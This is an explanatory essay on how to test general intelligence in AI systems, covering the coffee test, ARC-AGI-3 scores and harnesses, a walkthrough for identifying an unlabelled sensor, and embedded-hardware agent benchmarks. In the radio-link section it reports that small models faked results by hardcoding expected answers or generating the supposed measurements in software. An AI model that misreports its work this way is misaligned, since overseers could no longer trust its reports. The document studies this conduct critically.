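Suppose two robots learn to make equally good coffee. Both start with a fifth of the information they need, so P is 0.2, and both have a G of 0.5. One robot absorbs each lesson at once, and its E is 0.2. The other needs the same lesson several times. Each repetition adds to E because the robot still hasn't absorbed the information, which brings its E to 0.6. If V is 1, the quick learner scores 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 and the slow one scores 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

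Chollet uses a small example to explain why generalization is more than finding a simple rule. On a number line, the point −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if greater than zero", but it fails when the next point, −0.1, turns out to be "true". A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one would get it right. The shortest account of past experience can leave out information that is useful later.

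Nobody can calculate I for a real robot, because no general procedure can find the shortest program that produces a given result, and nobody knows the shortest one for making coffee in a strange house. Chollet acknowledges that the value of each task is also subjective. He meant his definition of intelligence as a guide for designing tests and did not claim it was the one true definition. Its practical consequences are easier to apply. The tasks should be unknown to the system and its developers, the examiner should list all the knowledge the tasks assume, and developers should not be able to raise a score by generating endless practice material.

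People do not always care how efficiently a system learns. Someone who buys a robot to make dinner may not care whether it learned from ten lessons or ten million. Chollet agrees that measuring skill is right if one wants the system only to do the task exactly as specified. Measuring skill is not enough for a system that has to cope with things its developers did not plan for, and he counts household robots among these.

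### Coffee in a stranger's house

The Foresight Institute's version of the coffee test, which it calls the Wozniak Test, requires a machine to make coffee in any randomly chosen home. The institute treats it as a special case of the "employment test" that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005 to measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson's sample of jobs included housekeeping cleaner, which covers making coffee and much more, and small engine repairer, which is closer to the device test.

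Making a cup of coffee combines several different abilities:

| Step | What it mainly tests | What can be different in a strange house |
|---|---|---|
| Find the kitchen | Search | The layout, closed doors, stairs |
| Work out how this household makes coffee | Knowledge | A filter machine, a moka pot, a jar of instant coffee |
| Find the coffee, a mug and a filter | Search, guided by knowledge of where people keep things | Coffee in the freezer, mugs in the dishwasher |
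| Open cupboards, bags and lids | Dexterity | Child locks, stiff lids, a folded bag with a clip |
| Work out the controls | Knowledge, then search by trial | Unlabelled buttons, a machine that is off at the wall |
| Add the right amounts of coffee and water | Dexterity and knowledge | A water tank that lifts out, no measuring spoon |
| Start the machine and check that it is working | Knowledge | A warning light, a misplaced jug |
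| Pour the coffee and bring it to someone | Dexterity | A full mug, a narrow gap, a cat |

An overall pass or fail would not show which of these abilities a robot lacks, and it would make small weaknesses look large. A robot that succeeds at each of the eight steps 95 per cent of the time, but cannot recover from a mistake, will deliver coffee in only about 66 per cent of homes. A robot that notices a mistake and tries again can do much better than one that is slightly more precise at each step.

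Marcus's version, which requires the robot to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, is much harder. A cook has to judge when food is done, manage several tasks at once and keep the food safe to eat. "Competent" also needs a definition, since a robot that makes excellent omelettes and nothing else would hardly qualify. The examiner would have to choose a menu and keep it from the developers, who could otherwise train the robot on those dishes and leave only the kitchen unfamiliar.

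Sarathy and Scheutz call a problem a MacGyver problem if an agent can solve it with the actions available to it but not with those it currently knows about. An unfamiliar kitchen does not necessarily pose one. A robot that can use filter machines may have to search for the coffee, but once it finds everything it can make coffee as usual. If the household has run out of filter papers, the robot has to discover that a paper towel will hold the grounds, or that it can let them settle in a jug. To test this kind of improvisation, an examiner could remove one of the usual items from each kitchen without telling the developers which, after checking that a person can still make coffee without it.

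Some robots have already worked in homes that were absent from their training data. *π0.5* (2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes one such trial of a robot-control model of the same name. The training data included household tasks in about 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. The company then tested the model in three real homes that were not in the data, on jobs such as putting dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and objects in a drawer. In related experiments, performance improved as the company added more training homes, and with about 100, the model did nearly as well as one trained in the test homes themselves. This is good evidence that a robot can learn to cope with new rooms and new examples of familiar objects. It is weaker evidence about new kinds of object or unforeseen situations, because the company knew in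 advance what sort of job the robot would do. The scores also measured how much of each job the robot completed, so a robot asked to make coffee would earn substantial credit for finding the mug and filling the machine, even if it never started the machine.

Three homes are also too few for a coffee test. A robot that succeeded in all three randomly chosen homes could still have a true success rate as low as 37 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show a rate above 90 per cent, it would have to succeed in about 30 homes without a failure. Someone other than the developers should choose the homes, and nobody should adapt the robot to them beforehand. The examiner should also rule out remote control, since a hidden human operator could provide all the knowledge and much of the skill. No published trial appears to meet these conditions, so nobody can yet credibly claim to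 have passed the coffee test.

### Games without instructions

Computer games make it much easier to control what is new. In 2019, Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of a coloured grid changing according to a rule and has to apply that rule to another grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that he co-founded, now maintains the series. The series' third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the puzzles with games in March 2026.

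*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how its games work. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to explore, form an idea of how the game works, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The game waits for the player to act, so fast reactions don't help. Each game has several levels, of which the first is easy and later ones combine what the player has learned.

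Working out what a key does is a little like a MacGyver problem, because the player has to learn what is possible before making a plan. But the description of a MacGyver problem includes the goal, and here the player has to work out the goal as well.

The games' designers tried to rely only on what Chollet calls core knowledge, which people seem to have from an early age. It includes the ideas that objects persist and collide, that some things pursue goals, and that one thing can be inside another. The games contain no words, numbers or pictures of familiar objects, and they don't use conventions such as green for "go". A kitchen test can't exclude learned knowledge this way, because someone who has never seen a tap or a kettle is at a large disadvantage, however quickly they learn.

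The designers also had to decide when two games were different enough. They considered whether one program could solve both games and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games probably had too much in common. This practical test resembles Chollet's use of program length to measure how much one task reveals about another.

### The hidden games and the human baseline

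The foundation published 25 of the 135 games. It uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk that the games will leak. It keeps the last 55 for its competition and gives only a few partners access to them. The hidden games are harder than the public ones, and many of their mechanics are different.

That last precaution came from experience with the earlier puzzles. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt contained grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or the colours the numbers stood for. The model still used the correct colours in its reasoning. The foundation took this as strong evidence that ARC puzzles were well represented in the training data. The model could have benefited without seeing the hidden puzzles, because companies can generate millions of similar ones and train on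 the solutions.

Scores on the public games are therefore hard to interpret. The foundation released a program that gets 100 per cent on them by replaying moves people made. Researchers still use the public games, partly because the hidden ones are not available for general academic use. *Schema* (2026) and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026) both tested agents on all 25 public games. Such experiments can compare ways of building an agent, but the developers could have studied the games first.

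The foundation often says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, which does not mean that every person can. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation accepted it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter. It then ranked the people who completed a level by how many actions they used, and took the middle one as the human baseline. If h is that number and a is the number of actions the AI system used, the score for the level is

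level score = (h / a)<sup>2</sup>,

with a small bonus for beating the baseline, up to a limit. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1 per cent. In practice the foundation stops a system at five times the baseline to save money. Later levels count for more than earlier ones, and a system gets nothing for levels it does not complete.

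A system can therefore succeed at much of the test and still score low. One that finished every level of every game with three times the baseline number of actions would score only about 11 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48 per cent under the same rules. This is compatible with the foundation's 100 per cent, because the baseline leaves out people who gave up on a level, and squaring the ratio sharply lowers slower players' scores.

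### From half a per cent to 99.9

When the foundation released a preview of the games in 2025, its president, Greg Kamradt, said in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that no AI had beaten even one level in internal testing. The winner of a competition held that summer, a small neural network that learned which actions were likely to change the picture, scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. It explored as widely as it could to find a solution, which is closer to trial and error than to understanding the game. For the finished games, the foundation required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although it allowed lucky wins on the easy first level.

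At launch in March 2026, the best of the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The foundation also published a second score of 99.9 per cent that day, for the same model on the same hidden games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two scores came from different harnesses. The foundation's Standard harness is the same for all companies' models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and shortens the record of the game when the record gets too long, which is called compaction.

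| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts, made a large difference under the Standard harness and almost none under the Provider Adapter. Astra did far better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning and only its notes.

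OpenAI had described the reason in July, when it investigated the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The foundation's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in this explanation, but the foundation's runs with Astra later showed the same pattern on the hidden games.

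### Testing a model or testing a harness

A model needs a harness to play a whole game, so every ARC-AGI-3 score measures the model and harness together, including the scores from the foundation's minimal set-up. Whether a score shows how the model handles an unfamiliar game depends on whether the harness contains help with that particular game.

Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness after working with a few public games. In a version of one game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but in another the model scored 0 with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that part of the intelligence in such a result came from the people who designed the harness. By contrast, the Provider Adapter keeps a model's reasoning and shortens its records. Both features would help with many long tasks, and neither contains a strategy for an ARC game. The jump from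 62.7 to 99.9 per cent is therefore evidence that Astra could already discover the rules but often lost track of what it had discovered.

The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies, because the conditions are the same, while the higher one is a better estimate of what Astra can do with the memory it was built to use. Mixing them is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7 with 7.8, which is still a very large improvement in a short time.

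TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level. It does not say whether the games were public or hidden, and a perfect result on the public games would be much less impressive. News reports also differ about the adapter. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes it as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW writes that it uses documented features any developer can call. Both could be partly right if anyone can use these features, but only with OpenAI's models.

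As a result, the foundation now publishes scores both with and without a harness. In March it had intended to publish official scores without any harness, because it believed a general intelligence should not need special help. It had also predicted that the most useful general ideas from harnesses would end up in companies' own services.

### How new the games were to Astra

Astra also learned the games with little trial and error. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected even successful AI systems to need much more exploration than people. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes to itself recorded objects, rules and positions in its own compact notation, along with plans such as lengthening one part of a mechanism before shortening another.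 This is some evidence that Astra had an internal model of the game, though the notes alone cannot prove that it used them to choose its moves.

It is harder to know how much Astra had practised beforehand. Because the games were hidden, the model probably hadn't memorised solutions, but OpenAI could have trained it on many similar games, deliberately or not. The foundation wanted its official results to discount such training, but it can't inspect everything that went into a commercial model. In Chollet's terms, counting actions roughly measures experience with the new game but captures almost none of the model's prior knowledge.

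Astra needed fewer moves than most people but cost much more per game. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

The foundation does not regard Astra as an artificial general intelligence. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the open-ended real world. ARC-AGI-3 shows that a system can cope with new examples and, to a large extent, new kinds of game. But its designers wrote all the rules, so it contains few situations they did not foresee.

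### Whether the test should include a body

A stranger's kitchen varies in ways that no designer planned, such as how a drawer sticks or a bag of coffee splits. An examiner who uses real homes doesn't have to create this variety, whereas a game contains only what someone has programmed, apart from the occasional bug. George Hotz made a similar point about simulators when he argued that robots have to learn on the actual machine. Mistakes also have lasting effects in a kitchen, where a robot that breaks the only jug has to finish the task without it. An ARC-AGI-3 player can restart a level with one action.

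The main argument against requiring a body is that the test then mixes too many abilities. Chollet wanted tests to avoid demands unrelated to intelligence, and considered the reflexes that control a human body too specific to be of interest. Melnik and colleagues similarly left most robotics benchmarks out of their survey because these tests often depend more on control, perception and navigation than on physical reasoning. A kitchen also favours human-like bodies, since its counters, taps and cupboard handles suit human height and hands. A low robot on wheels may fail to reach the coffee even if it understands the task. Real homes are also hard to reuse. Once the first robot has opened the bag and moved the mugs, the second faces a different test.

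A test that needs no body can still have such complications. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text games in which players have to discover the rules, rewrote the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. People had been more efficient than AI systems in the original games, but they were not in the text versions. Some of the human lead may therefore have come from skill with pictures and space rather than from a better way of discovering rules. Five games are a small sample, though, and some of the puzzles were too spatial to reproduce exactly in text.

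Whether a test should include a body depends on what the examiner wants to check. Success at a game doesn't show that a system can cook, but an examiner can test a claim about learning in general more cheaply and fairly without a body. In the coffee test, an examiner can separate poor hardware from poor understanding by having a person operate the same robot remotely, seeing only through its cameras and using only its arms. If that person can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and the AI system can't, the robot's body is not what stopped the system.

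## Connecting and using an unfamiliar device

In the device test, an AI system may need hands only to connect the device. If a person connects it, the system can do the rest from a computer by sending commands and reading the replies. The result then doesn't depend on how well a robot handles objects, but the system still has a lot of work to do before it can use the device for something.

### From the plug to a useful result

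This work has six stages:

1. Power and wiring. The device needs the right voltage and enough current, and every wire has to go to the right pin. A mistake here can destroy the device before the test has properly begun.
2. Detection. The computer has to register that something is there and find out how to address it.
3. Identification. The system has to work out what kind of device it is, and often the exact model.
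4. Driver or protocol. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages with a device, such as which bytes to send and in what order. A driver is a program that follows these rules on behalf of other programs.
5. Calibration. The system has to convert the device's raw numbers into real quantities such as degrees, or find out how far a motor turns for a given command.
6. Use for a purpose. The device has to do something that somebody wants, such as showing whether a cellar is too damp for storing books.

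A fault at one stage can look like a fault at another. If a device doesn't reply, someone may have swapped two wires, the program may be using the wrong address, or the chip may be dead. An agent that considers only its own program will keep rewriting it even when the problem is a loose wire.

### What a USB device sends

How much work remains depends partly on the type of connection. The USB standard covers detecting a device and much of identifying it. When someone plugs in an ordinary USB 2 device, a resistor inside it raises the voltage on one of the data wires, and the computer detects the change. The computer then resets the device, assigns it an address and requests short data blocks called descriptors.

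The device descriptor contains a vendor number, a product number and usually a code for the device's class, although many devices give the class in a later descriptor instead. Other descriptors list how much current the device needs and what interfaces it has. An interface is a separate function, such as the camera or the microphone in a webcam. Each interface has endpoints, which are channels that carry data in one direction.

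A class is a published agreement about how devices of a certain kind communicate. Keyboards and mice belong to the human interface device class, and memory sticks usually belong to the mass storage class. Operating systems come with drivers for the common classes, so a new keyboard works at once even if its maker was founded after the operating system came out. The keyboard also sends the driver a description of which bits in its messages stand for which keys.

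A maker can instead use the hexadecimal class code 0xFF, which means "vendor-specific". The computer can still read the vendor and product numbers and find the endpoints, but it has no information about what the bytes mean. If the operating system includes a driver for that vendor and product, the device still works. Otherwise, someone has to find the driver or work out the protocol.

Descriptors contain only what the maker put in them. A malicious memory stick can present itself as a keyboard and type commands, so a matching driver doesn't prove what the object is.

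### An unlabelled sensor on two wires

I2C is a simpler kind of connection, common between chips inside appliances. Several chips share two wires, one for data and one for timing, and each chip responds to its own address. The Linux kernel document *How to instantiate I2C devices* explains that I2C hardware, unlike USB hardware, cannot list the connected chips, so the software has to know which chips are there and which addresses they use.

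Suppose an examiner gives an agent a small circuit board with one tiny chip on it. The only markings are the names of four pins, for power, ground, data and timing. The chip is a BME280, a Bosch sensor that measures temperature, humidity and air pressure, but the agent doesn't know this.

The agent must first choose a voltage. According to Bosch Sensortec's *BME280 Datasheet* (2018), the chip needs between 1.71 and 3.6 volts, so 5 volts could destroy it. But the chip also comes on ready-made boards that accept more. Robu.in's *Waveshare BME280 Environmental Sensor, Temperature, Humidity, Barometric Pressure* (2022), a shop's page for one of these boards, lists either 3.3 or 5 volts. If the agent doesn't know which kind of board it has, it should choose 3.3 volts, which suits both.

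The agent then scans the wires by trying each of the 112 ordinary addresses in turn. A chip acknowledges its address by pulling the data wire to a low voltage. The scan finds one chip, at address 0x76, so the power and wiring are probably right, but the address doesn't identify the chip. On the board that Robu.in sells, the BME280's default address is 0x77, and connecting a certain pin to ground changes it to 0x76. The eyes17lib sensor library's documentation, *BMP280 / BME280*, gives 0x76 for both the BME280 and the BMP280, a similar chip that can't measure humidity. Some pressure sensors from other makers use the same address.

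The address gives the agent a list of candidate chips, and it can rule out most of them by reading an identity register, a numbered storage location that holds a code for the type of chip. Bosch Sensortec's *BME280 series humidity sensor design guide* recommends reading register 0xD0 as the first check after switching the sensor on. The BME280 driver in ESPHome, a home-automation system, stops with an error unless the value is 0x60. But the agent has no reason to read that register unless it already suspects a Bosch sensor, because another maker's chip may store something else there.

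Sometimes the value matches nothing on the list. In *BME280 CHIP_ID wrong*, a post on Bosch's user forum, Hpmax described a board that returned 0x45 where the software expected 0x60. A moderator first suggested checking the address. An agent could also reread the register several times, because a loose wire would probably produce varying values, while a different chip would return 0x45 every time.

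Once the agent has the right chip, it has to convert the raw measurements correctly. Each BME280 stores its own correction factors, which the driver has to load and apply. Without them, the program gets numbers that rise and fall with the temperature but are not in degrees.

Even a program that does all this can produce a wrong reading. If the chip is really a BMP280, eyes17lib returns a humidity of 0, which looks like a measurement of very dry air. The only way to find out whether a reading is right is to compare it with the world. Bosch Sensortec's *BME280*, a two-page product flyer, gives figures that make such comparisons possible:

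- Humidity is accurate to within 3 percentage points, and the sensor responds in about a second. The reading should therefore be close to that of a good hygrometer in the same room, and it should jump when someone breathes on the chip.
- Random noise in the pressure reading is about 0.2 pascals, equivalent to 1.7 centimetres of height. Lifting the board by a metre should lower the pressure by about 12 pascals, or 60 times the noise. The person lifting it should hold it by the edge, because warming the chip by 5 °C could shift the reading by as much as 7.5 pascals.

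The agent also needs to know something about the reference it uses for comparison. Weather reports normally give air pressure as it would be at sea level. In a house 400 metres up, a correct sensor reads nearly 50 hectopascals less than the report, and an agent that adjusts the reading to match will make it wrong. The sensor's position matters too. A sensor next to a warm processor may measure the air around it accurately and still not show how humid the cellar is.

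### Four grades of difficulty

The BME280 is still fairly easy because it has a lot of documentation. An examiner can make the device test harder by choosing a device that has less documentation or one that mistakes can damage.

| Grade | Example | What the system can rely on | What success would show about understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A USB keyboard | A driver in the operating system | Almost nothing, because the driver does the work |
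| Documented but uncommon | An unlabelled I2C sensor | Datasheets, example programs, other people's advice | It can find the right information, apply it and check the result |
| Undocumented but observable | A lamp whose remote control uses a private protocol | Signals it can record and effects it can see | It can form ideas about how a device works and test them |
| Undocumented and easy to damage | A motorised arm with nothing to stop it bending too far | The same, but some experiments would break the arm | It can also predict what a command will do before sending it |

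An agent could control the lamp by recording the message that each button sends and playing it back, but this would show little understanding. It could instead compare the messages, find the byte that changes with the brightness, and notice that the last byte is a checksum of the others. It could then write a message for a brightness that has no button. If the lamp responds as predicted, this is good evidence that the agent has an internal model of the protocol.

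*Tool Use for Autonomous Agents* (2005) proposes a "tooling test" with a similar progression. It begins with tools whose workings are visible, such as a pole for reaching an object, and moves on to harder stages with hidden mechanisms, such as the levers of a machine in a closed housing. Hiding the mechanism lets the examiner see how the agent explores. If the agent makes no progress, a helper can demonstrate the right sequence, and the examiner can change the inside of the machine to see how much the agent learned from the demonstration.

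The paper also describes a useful control from research on animals. An animal has to push food out of a transparent tube without letting it drop through a hole in the bottom. The experimenters then turn the tube over, so the hole is on top and no longer matters. The animal's behavior can then show whether it understood what the hole did or only learned to avoid it. An examiner could similarly replace a lamp that needs a wake-up message before each command with one that never sleeps. An agent that stops sending the message has probably understood its function, but one that continues may only be cautious, since the extra message does no harm.

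Capuchin monkeys often got the food by quickly trying one strategy after another. One monkey unwrapped the tape from a bundle of reeds that was too thick for the tube, then tried to push the food out with the tape. An agent could get the lamp working this way, but it would probably break the motorised arm. With the arm, it would do better to record signals before sending any, start with the smallest reversible movements, and limit the motor's current. George Hotz's proposal for code that can learn to control any robot without breaking it belongs to the same grade as the arm.

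### What the agents knew beforehand

Four benchmarks from 2026 cover parts of this work, and all involve microcontrollers, which are small computers on a single chip. A microcontroller runs a stored program, called firmware, that controls components such as sensors, displays and motors.

*Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development* (Li, Cheng et al., 2026) introduced IoT-SkillsBench, which uses real boards. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco et al., 2026) used a simulated microcontroller that runs industrial equipment. *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara et al., 2026) connected agents to real radio equipment. *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) introduced a large set of simulated circuits.

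| Benchmark | Hardware | What the agent received | What the agent had to do | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Three real boards, 23 kinds of attached part | The task and all the pin connections | Write the program without seeing it run | A person watching the board |
| García-Carrasco and colleagues | A simulated microcontroller, with sensor readings as lines of text | A full description of the required behaviour | Write the program and tests for it | Hidden tests |
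| Shah and colleagues | Two software-controlled radios, a radio tag and a commercial receiver, all real | The name, role and wiring of every device | Write firmware, set up the radios and measure the result | An independent check of the recorded signals |
| Zhao and colleagues | Four simulated boards, 41 kinds of attached part | The required behaviour and a wiring table | Find software for the parts, then write and test the program | Hidden tests of the simulated hardware |

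In all four benchmarks, people had chosen the parts and settled the wiring before the agent started. The agent did not have to identify the parts, so the benchmarks mostly cover the driver, calibration and use. The study by García-Carrasco and colleagues is furthest from the device test because the microcontroller has no sensors or motors attached, real or simulated. For example, a tank's water level arrives as the text "SENSE LEVEL 25". The study by Shah and colleagues is closest because the agent has to get several real devices to work together and use instruments to check that they do.

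### Programs that run but do the wrong thing

Li and colleagues tested whether short notes help a model program real hardware. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 42 tasks on each of three boards. The tasks ranged from simple control of a single part to coordinating several sensors. The model worked with no notes, with notes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written from memory, or with notes by human experts. A person loaded each program onto the board and watched what happened, which took about 100 hours. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 42, that the model solved at the first attempt.

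| Programming framework | No notes | Notes by a model | Notes by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arduino | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| ESP-IDF | 26 | 26 | 40 |
| Zephyr | 24 | 19 | 39 |

Arduino is popular with hobbyists and has the most online tutorials, while Zephyr has far fewer. Without notes, the model failed 39 times in all. In 28 of these failures, the program loaded onto the board but then did the wrong thing or hung, so checking only whether the program built would have missed most of them.

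The expert notes helped a great deal, but the experts wrote them after seeing the model's failed programs for the same tasks. This let them correct mistakes the model would otherwise have repeated. The result shows that the model could follow good advice, but it is much weaker evidence that the notes would help with a part the experts had not considered.

With the expert notes and five attempts at each task, the model failed only two tasks. One involved a 5-volt clock module that made a 3.3-volt board unstable. The other involved a knob that sends signals as it turns, and manufacturers differ on which signal means clockwise. Li and colleagues attribute both failures to the hardware rather than the agent. In the device test, though, handling such problems is part of the task. A person with the knob would turn it and see which way the numbers went, but this agent had no chance to.

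García-Carrasco and colleagues did let agents run their programs. In the easiest of five tasks, the agent must switch a pump on when a tank's level falls below 30 and off when it rises above 80. Between those levels the pump must stay as it is, and it must stop if no new reading arrives for a second. The hardest task is to control a filter tank through several timed steps and recover from disturbances. Seven models attempted each task three times under each of four conditions, for 420 runs.

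In the main condition, the agent wrote its own tests, decided when it had finished, and submitted its program once. GPT-5.4 passed 14 of 15 runs, followed by Qwen3.5-27B with 9 and GPT-5.4-mini with 8. Only GPT-5.4 passed the filter tank in this condition, in two of three attempts. With 15 runs per model, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 45 percentage points or more, so the order of the middle models means little. Newer models would probably do better.

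The other conditions show where some of the weaker models went wrong. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B passed 4 of 15 runs when it had to rely on its own tests. It passed 8 when it could resubmit after learning only whether it had passed, and 10 when it received detailed error messages. It could often repair a fault once feedback had revealed it, but was much worse at finding faults itself. For instance, an agent might test the pump at levels of 20 and 90 but never at 50.

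### Letting the agent try the device

Zhao and colleagues measured how much experimenting helps an agent. Their simulator runs the same firmware as a real board and simulates the sensors, buttons, displays and networks connected to it. Eight models attempted 598 tasks at three levels of access. At the lowest level, the agent could only check that its program compiled. At the middle level, it could run the program and read the text it printed. At the highest level, it could also change the sensor inputs, press buttons and inspect the other parts.

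| Access | Tasks passed, all models |
|---|---|
| Compile only | 79.9% |
| Also run the program and read its printed output | 80.8% |
| Also change inputs and inspect the parts | 89.1% |

Being able to run the program made almost no difference by itself, because it led agents to fix 7.1 per cent of tasks but break 6.1 per cent that had been right. In one example, a sensor could measure either ultraviolet or visible light, but the agent's program set the wrong bit, so the sensor never switched to ultraviolet and the reading was always zero. Zero looked right because there is normally little ultraviolet light indoors. An agent that could change the inputs set the ultraviolet level to 1500, saw that the reading was still zero, and found the mistake. Breathing on the humidity sensor is a similar test, since it changes the input to see whether the reading changes.

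Some agents used the device poorly even with access to it. Zhao and colleagues examined 501 runs that still failed at the highest level. In 43 per cent of them, the agent overlooked a fault that was visible in its own test results, and in another 35 per cent it had tested only normal inputs. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 98.2 per cent of all tasks with full access, which leaves little room for improvement on documented parts with known wiring.

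The researchers also loaded 60 of the programs onto real boards, and 59 behaved as they had in the simulator. The exception involved an electronic compass. According to its datasheet, the chip does not update its output until a program has read all three axes. One program read only two, so its heading froze in the simulator, but it worked on the real board because the chip there was a clone without this restriction. Tests on real hardware will sometimes include parts that differ from the datasheet, which a simulator that follows the datasheet cannot reproduce.

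### Radio links and false reports

Shah and colleagues set four tasks of increasing difficulty. The agent first had to transmit a plain radio wave, then send and decode packets of data. Next, it had to program a tag that has no transmitter of its own and sends data by changing how it reflects another radio's signal. In the last task, it had to get a commercial receiver to accept 500 packets from the tag. A timing error of 0.5% can make the receiver reject every packet, even though the program compiles and runs without errors.

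Six models attempted each task once with an ordinary coding harness and once with a harness called LoopHIL, which provides ready-made tools for each device, expert notes, and automatic checks that point to the device at fault. The models completed 13 of 24 runs with the ordinary harness and 19 of 24 with LoopHIL. On the hardest task, one model succeeded with the ordinary harness and five succeeded with LoopHIL. Every model that completed a task with the ordinary harness also completed it with LoopHIL.

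Each combination was run only once, so some of these differences could be luck, though all six changes went in the same direction. The models received all of LoopHIL at once, so which part helped most is unclear. On the hardest task, its tools saved the agent from configuring the commercial receiver from scratch. That helps an engineer, but it removes some of the work the device test is meant to assess. The ordinary harness is therefore the better guide to how a model copes with an awkward device, and only Claude Opus 5.5 completed the hardest task with it.

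Checking the recorded signals showed that the agent had reported results the hardware did not support in seven runs with the ordinary harness and four with LoopHIL. All eleven came from the two smallest models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In the ordinary-harness runs, the agent wrote the expected answer into the program, reported values that no measurement could produce, or generated the supposed measurement in software. A judge who relied on the agent's report would have counted these runs as successes.

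Agents with the ordinary harness also transmitted too much power. On the first task they exceeded the requested level by up to 19 decibels, transmitting at about 80 times the requested power. They may have failed to calibrate the radio, since radios of this kind normally take an amplification setting rather than a power in milliwatts. LoopHIL kept to the requested power because its own code enforced the limit. Nothing broke, but the same mistake with a heater or a motor could ruin the device, and the hardest grade of the test carries that risk.

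Better instruments helped some agents more than others. When the researchers added a logic analyser, which records the signals on a pin, the number of models that completed the tag task rose from four to five out of six with LoopHIL, but fell from three to two without it. One agent found that the tag's processor was not running but still blamed the wiring. A harder version of the last task also required the agent to reduce the tag's power consumption, and only one model in six completed it with LoopHIL. The agents had no extra time for this, and changes that saved power could disrupt the timing the receiver depended on.

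### A robot dog and a beach ball

The benchmarks start after someone has connected the hardware. Two experiments at Anthropic, which develops Claude, included connecting it. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes the first, from August 2025. Eight employees with little experience of robots formed two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. Each team had one day to make a commercial four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then through a program of their own, and finally without human control.

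The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, which could be done in several ways, and some of the information online was wrong. The team without Claude believed an incorrect claim, gave up on the easiest method, and made so little progress that the organisers eventually gave them a hint. They didn't get usable data from the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, until near the end of the day.

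The team with Claude did not do better at everything. The team without it wrote its control program faster once it had connected to its robot, although the program was harder to use. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. People decided what to try and when to run it. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds without noticing that the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off.

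Before that experiment, the company had checked whether its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, could do the work alone. It could not, and got stuck connecting to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) tried again with Claude Opus 4.7 in *Project Fetch*, a sequel published in June. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the opening prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to go on to the next task. The model chose how to connect, read the sensors, and wrote the programs for steering the robot, tracking its position and detecting the ball.

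| | Time for the four tasks that both human teams completed | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

The line counts cover all the code each produced, including code for work outside those four tasks. Opus 4.7 failed to fetch the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but could not control where the ball went. People could do this with the hand-held controller after some practice, because they saw the ball drift and corrected the next movement. Neither human team had written a program that could do it, though a researcher with more experience of robots later succeeded.

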